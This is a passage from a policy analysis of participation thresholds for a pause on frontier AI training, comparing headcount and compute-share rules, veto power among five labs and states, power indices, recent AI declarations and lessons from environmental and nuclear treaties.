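The 38 per cent in the table depends on how many chips were in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

| Base | Size (H100e) | Share held by all five labs |
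|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 million | 31% |
| Chips in operation, three-month delay | 16 million | 38% |
| Chips in operation, six-month delay | 12 million | 51% |
| Chips the five labs use | 6.1 million | 100% |

If the threshold were half the world's operating compute, the five labs together would fall short under one assumption about installation and just meet it under the other. The three-month figure may also count too many of the rest of the world's chips as running. It implies that 16 million out of 20 million chips, or 80 per cent, were running worldwide, whereas Epoch AI assumes 69 per cent for Google. If 69 per cent held everywhere, the five labs' share would be about 44 per cent. The labs' chips and the world's chips should at least be counted at the same stage.

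The remaining chips serve smaller language-model developers, recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology, robotics and other work. Most of these users have little reason to sign a pause on training frontier models. Measuring shares against the world total therefore suits an agreement between states better than one between developers, because a state can commit all the chips under its jurisdiction, whatever they are used for.

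Percentages are easier to interpret if the base covers only the leading developers, but they then depend on which developers are included. Epoch AI has so far published estimates only for the largest American developers, so there are no comparable figures for Alibaba and DeepSeek, the two Chinese labs on the researchers' list of seven. DeepSeek's share would probably be small, since Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run an automated research assistant on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total.

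Drafters could also narrow the base to the compute that developers use for research and training. That would match the purpose of a pause more closely, and it would lower OpenAI's figure by about half, since inference took roughly half of its compute in 2025. But a developer can move chips from serving customers to training, so a count of training compute alone could be out of date within days.

### Counting chip supply instead

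A share rule could count chip production, so that the members would be the states able to cut off supply. Membership would then depend on which stage of production the drafters choose.

American companies design the large majority of AI chips. Epoch AI attributes over 60 per cent of total compute to Nvidia's chips and much of the remainder to Google's and Amazon's, and AMD is also American. Huawei is the main Chinese designer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a forecast that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028.

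Measuring chip supply by where chips are manufactured gives most of the weight to Taiwan and South Korea. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Under a rule that counted the supply of these machines, the Netherlands would hold 100 per cent despite having no notable AI developer. Finke's assumed founding group of NATO and China would include nearly all chip design and all of ASML's machine production, but little chip manufacturing.

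Shares from different stages of the supply chain cannot be added together, because a single Nvidia chip could count in full for the United States as designer, Taiwan as manufacturer and the Netherlands as equipment supplier, and so be counted three times. In its *AI chip components documentation*, Epoch AI measures how much of TSMC's advanced production, its packaging and the world's specialised memory each designer consumes. It credits all of this to the designer, even where another company, such as Broadcom, helped develop the chip. A treaty could instead credit the same wafers to the factory that made them. Drafters would have to pick one stage or set a separate percentage for each.

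Supply also differs from stock, which is all the chips that already exist. If the world's stock triples in a year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, two-thirds of the chips at the end of the year are new. Suppose a country begins with 5 per cent of a stock of 100 chips and buys 2 per cent of the 200 made that year. It ends with 9 chips out of 300, or 3 per cent. A rule that counted only yearly production would already put it at 2 per cent. Shares of the stock show who could train a large model today, and shares of production show where those stock shares are heading.

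### How quickly shares go out of date

OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million by the end of 2025. In 2025 it grew about 4.5 times while the world's stock tripled, so OpenAI's share of all chips sold rose from about 6 to 9 per cent. In its newsletter, Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if such a difference persisted. If the two largest developers hold 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their fleets each year while the world's stock triples, they hold 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Epoch AI doubts that growth at that rate can continue without dramatic economic change.

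Shares among the leading developers change even faster. At the end of 2024, Anthropic had about 209,000 H100e and the future SpaceXAI about 203,000. A year later, Anthropic had nearly twice as much as SpaceXAI. The Colossus 1 deal then transferred roughly 280,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic. Applied to the end-2025 figures, the deal would raise Anthropic's share of the five labs' compute from 19 to 24 per cent and cut SpaceXAI's from 10 to between 5 and 6 per cent. SpaceX's share as an owner would stay the same.

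Anthropic may also become a large owner. Broadcom says Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs, and Broadcom's chief executive has spoken of one gigawatt of them for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this is about 600,000 chips, which would provide about 1.4 million H100e, more than all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

Published estimates lag behind changes of this size. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an update to the sales data on 24 November 2026, but the estimates of each lab's use, published in September, describe the previous December. A fleet that quadruples every year would have grown almost threefold between December and September. An agreement could avoid the problem by fixing shares at a stated date, so that every party knew in advance how much its signature would count, but the percentages would soon no longer reflect who could train the next frontier model.

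## Who can start or block a pause under each rule?

Suppose the five American labs whose compute use Epoch AI has estimated were negotiating a pause. By Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, OpenAI was using 28.4 per cent of their combined compute, Google DeepMind 25.8, Anthropic 19.4, Meta 16.3 and SpaceXAI 10.0. These estimates are uncertain, but treating them as exact at first makes it easier to see how each rule works.

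A group of labs is sufficient if it meets the participation threshold, which allows it to start a pause. It is a minimal sufficient coalition if losing any one member would put it below the threshold. A veto holder is a lab that belongs to every minimal sufficient coalition. No group can meet the threshold without it, so it can block the pause by not signing.

### Any four labs, or 80 per cent of the compute

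A headcount rule requiring any four of the five labs has five minimal sufficient coalitions, each leaving out a different lab. The table gives each coalition's combined compute share.

| Lab that stays out | Share of the four that join | Any four labs? | 80 per cent of compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 90.0% | yes | yes |
| Meta | 83.7% | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | 80.6% | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 74.2% | yes | no |
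| OpenAI | 71.6% | yes | no |

No single lab can block a pause under the headcount rule. A pause could start with signatories holding 71.6 per cent of the compute while OpenAI, the largest of the five labs, kept training on 1.74 million H100e.

Under an 80 per cent share rule, the last two coalitions in the table fall short. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gain a veto, and a pause needs both of them plus any two of the other three labs. No group of three is enough, because the three largest labs together hold only 73.7 per cent.

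Subtraction shows which parties have a veto. If a party holds a share s of the base, all the others together hold 1 − s. They cannot reach the required share q without that party if 1 − s is less than q. So a party has a veto when

s > 1 − q

If a pause requires participants with 80 per cent of compute, any party with more than 20 per cent can block it alone. Google DeepMind is well above 20 per cent and Anthropic is just below. Under a headcount rule, a party's size makes no difference, and one party can block a pause alone only if the rule requires everyone to join.

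The same quantity, 1 − q, is the largest share of compute that can remain outside a pause when it starts. An 80 per cent rule can guarantee that outsiders hold no more than 20 per cent only by giving a veto to every lab with more than that. Drafters who want to be sure of including OpenAI therefore have to let OpenAI block the agreement. The headcount rule avoids this veto, but the biggest lab may be left out.

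Any two labs can block a pause under either rule by both staying out. This is true under the 80 per cent rule because even the smallest pair, Meta and SpaceXAI, holds 26.3 per cent of the compute.

### When a combined rule adds nothing

A combined rule that required four of the five labs and 80 per cent of their compute would give the same result as the 80 per cent rule alone, because any group with 80 per cent of the compute has at least four members. If drafters lowered the share to 60 per cent, the combined rule would give the same result as requiring four labs, because any four labs hold at least 71.6 per cent.

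With a headcount of four, both conditions matter only if the required share is between about 71.6 and 73.7 per cent. At 73 per cent, for example, the share condition rules out a group of the four labs other than OpenAI, and the headcount rules out OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have enough compute but are only three labs. This range is much narrower than the uncertainty in the estimates, so drafters couldn't be confident of choosing a share within it.

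Under a rule that requires three labs and half the compute, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not start a pause by themselves, although they hold 54.3 per cent of the compute. Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI could not either, because together they hold 45.7 per cent. Any other group of three could start a pause, and no single lab could block one.

### How much power a share gives

Labs without a veto can still differ in how often their signature matters. The Banzhaf index, named after John Banzhaf though Lionel Penrose devised it in 1946, measures this difference. It counts a swing each time a member of a sufficient group could make that group fall short by leaving. A party's index is its share of all the swings across every sufficient group.

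Four groups are sufficient under the 80 per cent rule.

| Sufficient group | Members whose exit would break it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta | all four |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, SpaceXAI | all four |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | all four |
| All five labs | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |

That makes 14 swings. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have four each, for an index of 4/14, or 29 per cent. Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI have two each, or 14 per cent. Anthropic has nearly twice as much compute as SpaceXAI but no more power, because the veto holders need the support of any two of the three smaller labs.

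Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed another index in 1954. If the labs sign one at a time, the lab whose signature first brings the total up to the threshold is pivotal, and a lab's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. Five labs can sign in 120 orders. Under the 80 per cent rule, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are each pivotal in 42 of them (35 per cent), and each of the other three in 12 (10 per cent).

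The Shapley–Shubik index gives the veto holders more power here because only a veto holder can be pivotal when it signs last. If a lab without a veto signs last, the first four have already met the threshold. The index assumes that labs sign one at a time in random order. Labs do sign one at a time, but the order is unlikely to be random.

At a lower threshold of 60 per cent, no lab has a veto, because none has more than 40 per cent. Five groups of three labs are minimal sufficient coalitions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind can start a pause with any one of the others, and Anthropic and Meta can start one with either OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Of the 25 swings, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have seven each, Anthropic and Meta have five each, and SpaceXAI has one. The Shapley–Shubik figures are close to each lab's share of the swings, at 28, 28, 20, 20 and 3 per cent.

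The next table gives the Banzhaf index at several thresholds. The second column shows how many of the 31 possible groups of labs could start a pause.

| Rule | Sufficient groups | Veto holders | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any four labs | 6 | none | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% of compute | 11 | none | 28% | 28% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
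| 70% of compute | 8 | none | 27% | 27% | 18% | 18% | 9% |
| 80% of compute | 4 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 29% | 29% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 85% of compute | 2 | all but SpaceXAI | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 90% of compute | 1 | all five | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

SpaceXAI's power rises, falls to zero and then jumps as the required share of compute increases. At 85 per cent, it has no power because the other four must all sign and together have enough compute without it. At 90 per cent, the other four fall just short, so SpaceXAI gets a veto. That veto depends on about 2,600 of its 615,000 H100e.

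A higher threshold also makes a pause harder to start. Eleven groups can start a pause at 60 per cent, but only one can at 90 per cent, where the share rule requires unanimity.

Both indices assume that the labs have no preferences about which other labs they join. If Meta, for example, would never sign, a pause under the 80 per cent rule would need all four other labs, so each of them would in effect have a veto. The formal vetoes don't depend on this assumption, because they follow from the compute shares.

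### How easily a veto changes hands

Anthropic's share is 0.6 percentage points below the 20 per cent that would give it a veto under the 80 per cent rule. If the other labs' figures stayed the same, it would need about 44,000 more H100e, an increase of less than 4 per cent. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Anthropic's compute extends 44 per cent above the median, so Anthropic may have had a veto at the end of 2025.

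Google DeepMind's veto is uncertain too. If its compute were at the bottom of its interval and the others' were at their medians, it would have 18 per cent of the total and no veto. The smaller total would raise Anthropic's share to 21 per cent, giving Anthropic a veto instead. OpenAI's veto is safer because the company would keep 22 per cent even at the bottom of its own interval.

Contracts can also change who has a veto. If the labs' shares reflected SpaceX's agreement to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Anthropic would have 24 per cent of the compute and become the third lab with a veto. A pause would then need OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, plus either Meta or SpaceXAI. Anthropic's Banzhaf index would rise from 14 to 27 per cent. Meta's would fall from 14 to 9 per cent, although Meta had no part in the deal and its own compute had not changed.

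The choice of base can also change who has a veto, and on a larger scale. Suppose the rule required 30 per cent of the world's compute and only these five labs could join. If the base is 16 million H100e, Epoch AI's reference figure for chips in operation, the labs need 4.8 million, or 78 per cent of their combined compute, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each have a veto. If the base is the 20 million H100e sold, they need 98 per cent, and all five would have vetoes. If the base is 12 million in operation, which assumes a longer installation delay, they need 59 per cent, and none would have a veto. An agreement that set the percentage but left the installation delay for later would therefore also leave open who could block a pause.

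### The White House accord and the Paris call

The two declarations that AI companies signed in autumn 2026 show how differently the rules can treat real lists of signatories, although neither declaration was a pause agreement or had a participation threshold.

Hindustan Times lists all five labs or their parent companies among the signatories to the White House accord. Together they account for all the compute on this roster, so they would meet any headcount or compute-share threshold. Nvidia's signature would add nothing to either count. If the rule counted chip supply instead, Nvidia could block a pause at any threshold above 40 per cent and start one alone at any threshold up to 60 per cent, because its chips make up more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute.

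The result depends on leaving Chinese labs off the roster. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says that its data should in principle also cover labs with less compute that compete on capability, such as the leading Chinese ones. On the researchers' list of seven, which includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, the accord would fall short of a six-signatory threshold but would probably still pass an 80 per cent share rule. To block it under the share rule, the two Chinese labs would together need more than 1.5 million H100e, over half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

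The Paris call came on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that French president Emmanuel Macron hosted for governments and AI companies. Its text, published in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), commits frontier developers to building mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training, and gives pauses as one example. A pause would need such mechanisms, but the text does not specify when anyone must stop.

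The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are not among them. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) also pointed out that Google and Meta were absent. Of the ten, only OpenAI and Anthropic are on the five-lab roster, and together they have 47.9 per cent of the compute.

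| Count | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed | 6 | 10 |
| Of the five labs | 5 | 2 |
| Share of the five labs' compute | 100% | 47.9% |
| Any four labs? | yes | no |
| 80 per cent of compute? | yes | no |

The Paris call has more company signatures than the accord but covers less than half as much compute. A headcount with no roster would rank the call higher, because Synthesia, which makes AI-generated video, would count as much as Google.

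The Paris call would need different additions under each rule. Adding Meta and SpaceXAI would bring it to four labs but only 74.2 per cent of compute, so the 80 per cent rule would require Google and either Meta or SpaceXAI. If the threshold were half the compute, OpenAI and Anthropic would miss it by about two points on the end-2025 figures, but they would reach 52.4 per cent if Colossus 1 were counted as Anthropic's.

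Even the number of signatures is open to dispute. The Canadian page lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's page, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also leaves out Sakana AI, so it lists nine companies instead of ten. Both pages give 9 November as the date of signing.

According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the leaders of all three extra states took part in the meeting. They may have signed after the Canadian government made its list, which it described as open to new endorsements, but that would not explain how a company dropped off. The wording also differs slightly, because the Dutch version and *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the French president's office, include verification among the areas that need immediate results,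 and the Canadian version does not.

The difference between the lists doesn't affect the lab count, since OpenAI and Anthropic are on both. But if a pause had required seven states, it would have been in force under The Hague's list and not under Ottawa's. Counting signatories is simple only if one office keeps the official list and every party accepts it.

### Counting states

The United States and China dominate frontier AI development, but the United States owns most of the compute. By Epoch AI's ownership figures, it has at least 78 per cent and China has just over 5 per cent, which leaves at most 17 per cent for everyone else.

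On these figures, a share rule for states would give the United States a veto at any threshold above 22 per cent and let it meet any threshold up to 78 per cent by itself. Between those two thresholds, the United States alone would decide whether the pause began. China would have a veto only if the threshold were above about 95 per cent.

Treating the rest of the world as a single bloc shows how little a share rule does for China.

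| Threshold | Groups that can start a pause | Banzhaf index: United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | the United States alone, or with anyone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | the United States with China or the rest of the world | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | the United States with the rest of the world | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 96% | all three together | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If the rest of the world acts as a bloc, raising the threshold from 80 to 90 per cent of compute means that China's signature makes no difference to whether a pause can start. The United States and China together hold about 83 per cent, which falls short of the new threshold, while the United States and the rest of the world hold 95 per cent without China. In practice the rest of the world is not a bloc, which makes a pause with a very high threshold even easier to block. At 96 per cent, any group of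 states with more than 4 per cent between them could stop it.

Counting rented and smuggled chips as China's would raise its share to about an eighth, so a pause with a 90 per cent threshold could not start without it. China might well dispute both the estimates and the definition. Under the ownership figures, the threshold would have to be above about 95 per cent to require China's participation, and small groups of other states could then also block the pause. The main reason to include China is that its developers could catch up while others stop, and its share of the world's chips does not measure that ability.

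When a rule counts states, the outcome depends on which states are eligible. If only states with a lab on the researchers' list of seven count, and each lab is assigned to its parent company's country, the eligible states are the United States and China. A rule that requires both gives each a veto, just as naming them would. Assigning labs by their own headquarters would add the United Kingdom, because Google DeepMind is based in London. A rule that required any two of the three states could then take effect without China or without the United States.

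If any state can count, a headcount is easy to meet without the United States or China. Six or nine states signed the Paris call, depending on the list, and their companies own at most 17 per cent of the world's compute. BetaKit doubted how effective the call could be without the two powers. Under a rule of any six states, a pause would still have taken effect, binding six governments while the two that matter most remained free to continue. Trump's signature on the White House accord, if it counted as his country's, would add one state to the headcount, though that state has at least 78 per cent of the compute.

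A rule that combines a minimum number of states with a minimum share of compute could still leave China optional. Requiring ten states and 80 per cent of the world's compute would make US participation necessary, but nine other states with a couple of percentage points between them could supply the rest. To make both countries necessary at a moderate threshold, the drafters would have to name them.

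## Does the choice of rule change whether developers and states join?

As Tabarrok's dike example showed, a party can free-ride on an agreement only if the agreement would go ahead without it. Economists have applied this to participation thresholds in environmental treaties, where each country would like the others to cut their pollution.

### Ten equal states

Suppose ten equal states can each hold back their AI development. A state that does so loses 10 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. A state that acted alone would be 7 worse off, so no state acts alone. If all ten act, each loses 10 and receives 30, for a net gain of 20.

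McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, find the smallest coalition worth joining by dividing each member's cost by the benefit its membership gives every state. Here that is 10/3, so a coalition needs four members. Each of the four receives 12 at a cost of 10, for a gain of 2. If one left, the other three would receive only 9 each and would leave too, so the first would lose its gain of 2. A fifth state would gain 5 by joining but gains 12 by staying out.

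So four states hold back while the other six each gain six times as much for doing nothing. Together the ten get 80 of a possible 200. With a hundred states the coalition would still have four members, and the world would get 4 per cent of the possible gain. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) has two models of treaties that no outside authority can enforce, and in both such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. But some real treaties have many members. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, points out that the standard model cannot explain them, and lists minimum participation clauses among six ways economists have modified it.

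A threshold changes the result as follows.

| Threshold | States that join | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 18 | 120 |
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 24 | 160 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | no outsiders | 200 |

With a threshold of eight, a member that left would give up 14 and get nothing, because the agreement would lapse. A ninth state would still stay out. With a threshold of ten, the agreement needs every state, so none can free-ride, but one refusal cancels it.

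### Would states choose a high threshold?

McEvoy and colleagues let the players vote on the threshold before anyone knows who will join. With a threshold of eight, a state equally likely to end up in any position has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 14 and a 20 per cent chance of gaining 24, or 16 on average. With a threshold of ten, it gains 20. States that care only about their own gains should therefore all vote for ten.

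In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice asked why countries that know they will be tempted to free-ride would bind themselves to a minimum participation threshold. In the published version of their three-stage game, countries do adopt a threshold that constrains them, but only some countries join the resulting coalition. They offer this as an explanation of why most environmental treaties contain minimum participation clauses.

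Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a good atmosphere*, found that the best number of ratifications to require for a greenhouse-gas treaty didn't depend much on circumstances, which would help drafters who know the costs only roughly. They also found that having many countries may improve a treaty's prospects, whereas Barrett was pessimistic about large groups.

The ten-state example shows how both could be right. If there were 20 states and all had to join, each would gain 50 instead of 20, so each would have more reason to sign. But more states could also refuse. If each state independently had a 95 per cent chance of signing, all ten would sign 60 per cent of the time, and all 20 only 36 per cent.

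### When the parties are unequal

*Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) models an agreement that is open to all countries, which differ from one another. Requiring all of them to join would be efficient, but they may settle on a less demanding rule.

To see who stays out in that case, suppose one of the ten states is large. It can supply four units of restraint at a cost of 10 each, and it gains 6 from every unit that anyone supplies. Each of the nine small states can supply one unit, also at a cost of 10, and gains 3 from every unit that anyone supplies.

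| Rule | Who stays out | Units supplied | Large state's gain | Small member's gain | Small outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any nine states | The large state | 9 of 13 | 54 | 17 | none outside |
| 75 per cent of units | Three small states | 10 of 13 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| All ten states | Nobody | 13 of 13 | 38 | 29 | none outside |

The headcount rule lets the large state stay out, while the share rule lets three small states stay out. The headcount result depends on who refuses first. If a small state announced first that it would stay out, the agreement could not take effect without the large state, which would join because it would gain 32 instead of nothing. In McEvoy's *Not It*, players who may opt out of a coalition like this should in theory race to opt out first. A large developer under a headcount rule would therefore have good reason to refuse early and publicly.

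The rule has a similar effect on the five American labs. Suppose each has an independent 80 per cent chance of signing. The table gives the chance that each lab's signature would decide whether the pause starts, and the chance that the pause would start without it.

| Rule | Lab | Its signature decides | The pause starts without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any four labs | Any of the five | 41% | 41% |
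| 80 per cent of compute | OpenAI or Google DeepMind | 72% | 0% |
| 80 per cent of compute | Anthropic, Meta or SpaceXAI | 20% | 41% |
| All five labs | Any of the five | 41% | 0% |

OpenAI has a much stronger reason to sign under the share rule than under the headcount rule, because it can no longer benefit from a pause it hasn't joined. SpaceXAI has a weaker reason. If each lab had an 80 per cent chance of signing under every rule, the pause would start 74 per cent of the time under the headcount rule, 57 per cent under the share rule and 33 per cent if all five had to sign. But a lab that could no longer free-ride would probably be more willing to sign, which could narrow the gap, though nobody has measured by how much.

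### What players did in the laboratory

McEvoy and colleagues tested their theory on 72 people, who played in groups of six for 20 rounds. Contributing cost a player 10, and each contribution that counted gave every player about 4.5. In half the groups every contribution counted, so the group did best when all six players contributed. In the other half, only the first three contributions counted.

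In each round, players first had a minute to vote on how many members an agreement would need, and they could see one another's votes. The number with the most votes became the threshold. Players then had another minute to decide whether to join, and could see how many others had already joined or refused. In the table, the efficient threshold is six for the first kind of group and three for the second.

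| Result | All six needed | Three enough |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the efficient threshold | 61% | 43% |
| Rounds in which the group adopted it | 72% | 49% |
| Success rate once the group had adopted it | 95% | 47% |
| Rounds in which any agreement formed | 85% | 48% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

The clause worked well when everyone was needed. When three players were enough, groups adopted the three-player threshold in 59 rounds, and the agreement failed in 31 of them. In 18 of those failures, the player who blocked the agreement had voted for that threshold in the same round.

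A player who refused at the decisive moment gave up money. In the groups where all players had the same payoffs, joining a three-player agreement was worth 3.5, while each of the three free-riders gained 13.5. McEvoy and colleagues think some players disliked being worse off than the free-riders enough to pay to prevent it. Players in the groups where three members were enough also cast 27 per cent of their votes for a threshold of six, which would have earned each member the same 3.5 and left no free-riders.

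The same dislike would affect the ten-state example. Suppose a state counts half of the others' average lead over it as a loss. In a coalition of four, the six outsiders are each 10 ahead of a member, so the nine other states lead it by 6.7 on average. Half of that is 3.3, more than the 2 that membership is worth, so the state would refuse to join. It would join a coalition of five, where membership is worth 5 and half the average lead is 2.8.

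AI developers may behave this way even if they don't care about fairness, since they can lose customers when a rival gains. Governments may too. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* describes the view of realist scholars of international relations that countries are reluctant to support a treaty that benefits a rival more, even if everyone gains. Still, 72 people playing for small sums are weak evidence about how a company or government would act. The groups also stayed together for all 20 rounds, so some players may have refused in order to make someone else pay next time.

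The results for unanimity were more mixed in *Climate Negotiations in the Lab*, an experiment on uncertain thresholds. Players with unequal costs held a non-binding vote on how much each should contribute, and the vote had to be unanimous. Groups often agreed on the best total and mostly kept to it, but groups that failed to agree did worse.

### What climate negotiators preferred

*Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (Kesternich, 2015) reports a survey that asked delegates to the international climate negotiations which participation rule a future treaty should have. Delegates from small countries with little bargaining power preferred a large minimum number of members, while those from industrialised countries favoured a small group of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition wanted low emission thresholds, which would let the treaty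 take effect without them.

The last preference fits the ten-state example, in which an outsider gains more than a member. The industrialised countries' preference is harder to explain by free-riding, because they would presumably have been in the club themselves. The survey recorded delegates' stated preferences, and a government might still ratify a treaty whose rule it disliked. But if AI negotiations followed the same pattern, states with little compute would ask for a headcount and the leading powers would ask for a club based on size. The parties would then argue about the threshold before any of them had decided whether to join.

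### Hold-outs and how to answer them

If all ten states must join, any one of them can ask for concessions in return for its signature. The other nine would each gain 20 from the agreement, so together they would concede up to 180 rather than lose it. Every other state could make the same demand, and the talks could fail even though a pause would benefit them all.

The threat works only if the states would keep the threshold at ten. If one state refused to join, the other nine would still gain 17 each by pausing without it, so they would have good reason to lower the threshold to nine. The most they would pay the hold-out to join would then fall to 27, since its membership is worth only 3 to each of them. Lowering the threshold would also give the hold-out another reason to refuse, because it would gain 27 as an outsider and only 20 as a member.

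An eighth or seventh state could then reason the same way, and the threshold could fall step by step to four. It would stop there because three states cannot gain from pausing alone. A high threshold therefore keeps states in only if the members can commit to not lowering it. Barrett's second model accounts for this problem by excluding agreements the parties would want to renegotiate, and its results are no more optimistic than those of his first.

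Drafters could set the threshold slightly below full participation from the start, so that no single state could block the agreement. *Flexible Integration*, a study of cooperation among groups of countries, treats requiring everyone to cooperate as an extreme response to free-riding and finds that minimum participation rules generally work better. With a threshold of nine, a lone hold-out could not demand concessions in return for joining, though it could still free-ride.

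Members can also penalize non-members. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, and that trade restrictions might do this. He warns that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. *Collective Reciprocity* distinguishes treaties whose members can deny a particular defector a benefit, such as market access, from treaties whose only sanction is that the whole agreement might fail.

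AI chips are a benefit of this kind, because members could refuse to sell them to outsiders. In the ten-state example, once the pause has started, staying out is worth 7 more than joining, however many states have joined. A chip embargo that lowered an outsider's payoff by more than 7 would therefore be enough to make it join. An embargo would work better against states that depend on imported chips than against those that make their own.

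### Why a pause is not like an emissions treaty

Because greenhouse gas emissions add up, a climate treaty loses roughly 5 per cent of its effect if countries with 5 per cent of emissions stay out, or somewhat more if polluting industries move to those countries. The ten-state example also assumes that contributions add up, so losing one state reduces the total gain from 200 to 180.

A pause could lose nearly all its effect if one capable developer stayed out. Even SpaceXAI, which had the least compute of the five labs, could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if it used its chips for nothing else and each ran at 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is around 5,000 times the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty.

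Suppose, as an extreme case, that the pause is worth 30 to each of ten developers, but only if all ten observe it. A developer that keeps training while the other nine stop would gain 50 from new customers and a larger lead.

| Threshold | Harms add up: member / outsider | One outsider is enough: member / outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 17 / 27 | −10 / 50 |
| 10 of 10 | 20 / no outsider | 20 / no outsider |

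If one outsider is enough to undo the pause, nobody should sign an agreement with a threshold of nine, because members would lose 10 and get nothing in return. With a threshold of ten, a developer that refuses gains nothing, because its rivals never stop. This threshold removes the reward for racing while the others hold back, but only until the pause starts. After that, a member that secretly resumed training could gain 50 instead of 20. In the additive example, a member that cheats secretly gains only 7 more than an honest one.

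Laboratory evidence also suggests that joining an agreement and complying with it are separate problems. In experiments by McEvoy (2008), average contributions rose significantly when an agreement needed everyone to join. But contributions fell when members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves, partly because many did.

How much a developer expects to gain by racing depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. A developer that saw a one-in-five chance of its own model causing it a loss of 400 would expect to lose 80 by racing, more than the 50 it would gain. A developer that thinks it can build AI safely, as Amodei does, would give the danger much less weight. The same threshold could therefore persuade one lab to join but not another, even if they had equal compute.

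The truth probably lies between the two columns, because a partial pause can gain time. MIRI's estimate is perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped. The value of a partial pause depends mainly on how soon the fastest outsider would catch up. An 80 per cent share rule would treat one outsider with 19 per cent of the compute and a model close to the frontier the same as 19 small outsiders with 1 per cent each, although the single outsider could end the pause's usefulness much sooner.

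The theory's account of free-riding holds after this change. A party still has the strongest reason to join when its refusal would cancel the pause, and a headcount rule still gives a large developer a chance to stay out. But Black and colleagues studied a greenhouse gas treaty, so their finding that the best threshold hardly depends on circumstances may not apply to a pause. The best threshold for a pause could change as soon as one more developer reached the frontier.

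Lowering the threshold is also a much weaker answer to hold-outs. It works against a state that could not train a frontier model anyway. But if OpenAI held out, the other four labs might not want to pause while the largest of the five kept training, even if the rule let them start the pause without it. OpenAI could then block the pause in practice, even though the rule gives it no veto.

If only a few developers can reach the frontier, a pause resembles the laboratory groups in which three contributions were enough. But any player in those groups could contribute, and players resented those who didn't, whereas less capable developers cannot race whether or not they sign a pause. A threshold limited to the capable developers might therefore cause less resentment than the experiment suggests, as long as the others stay far enough behind.

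## What happened when treaties counted members, shares or both?

Governments have set participation thresholds for treaties on weapons, the atmosphere and shipping. The eight treaties below use headcount, named-party or combined rules, and none uses a share rule alone. In those that count a share, the base chosen for calculating it can cause problems.

### Fifty ratifications without a nuclear-armed state

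Under Article 15 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the ban took effect 90 days after the fiftieth state ratified, whichever states those were. In July 2017, 122 governments voted for the text. Honduras became the fiftieth to ratify in October 2020, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined, nor had any NATO member.

The rule gave the nuclear-armed states no way to block the treaty, as its supporters intended, but the resulting ban binds only states with no nuclear weapons to give up. If the treaty had instead required members to hold 60 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads, Russia and the United States would each have had a veto, because each owns more than 40 per cent. The treaty would then almost certainly not be in force.

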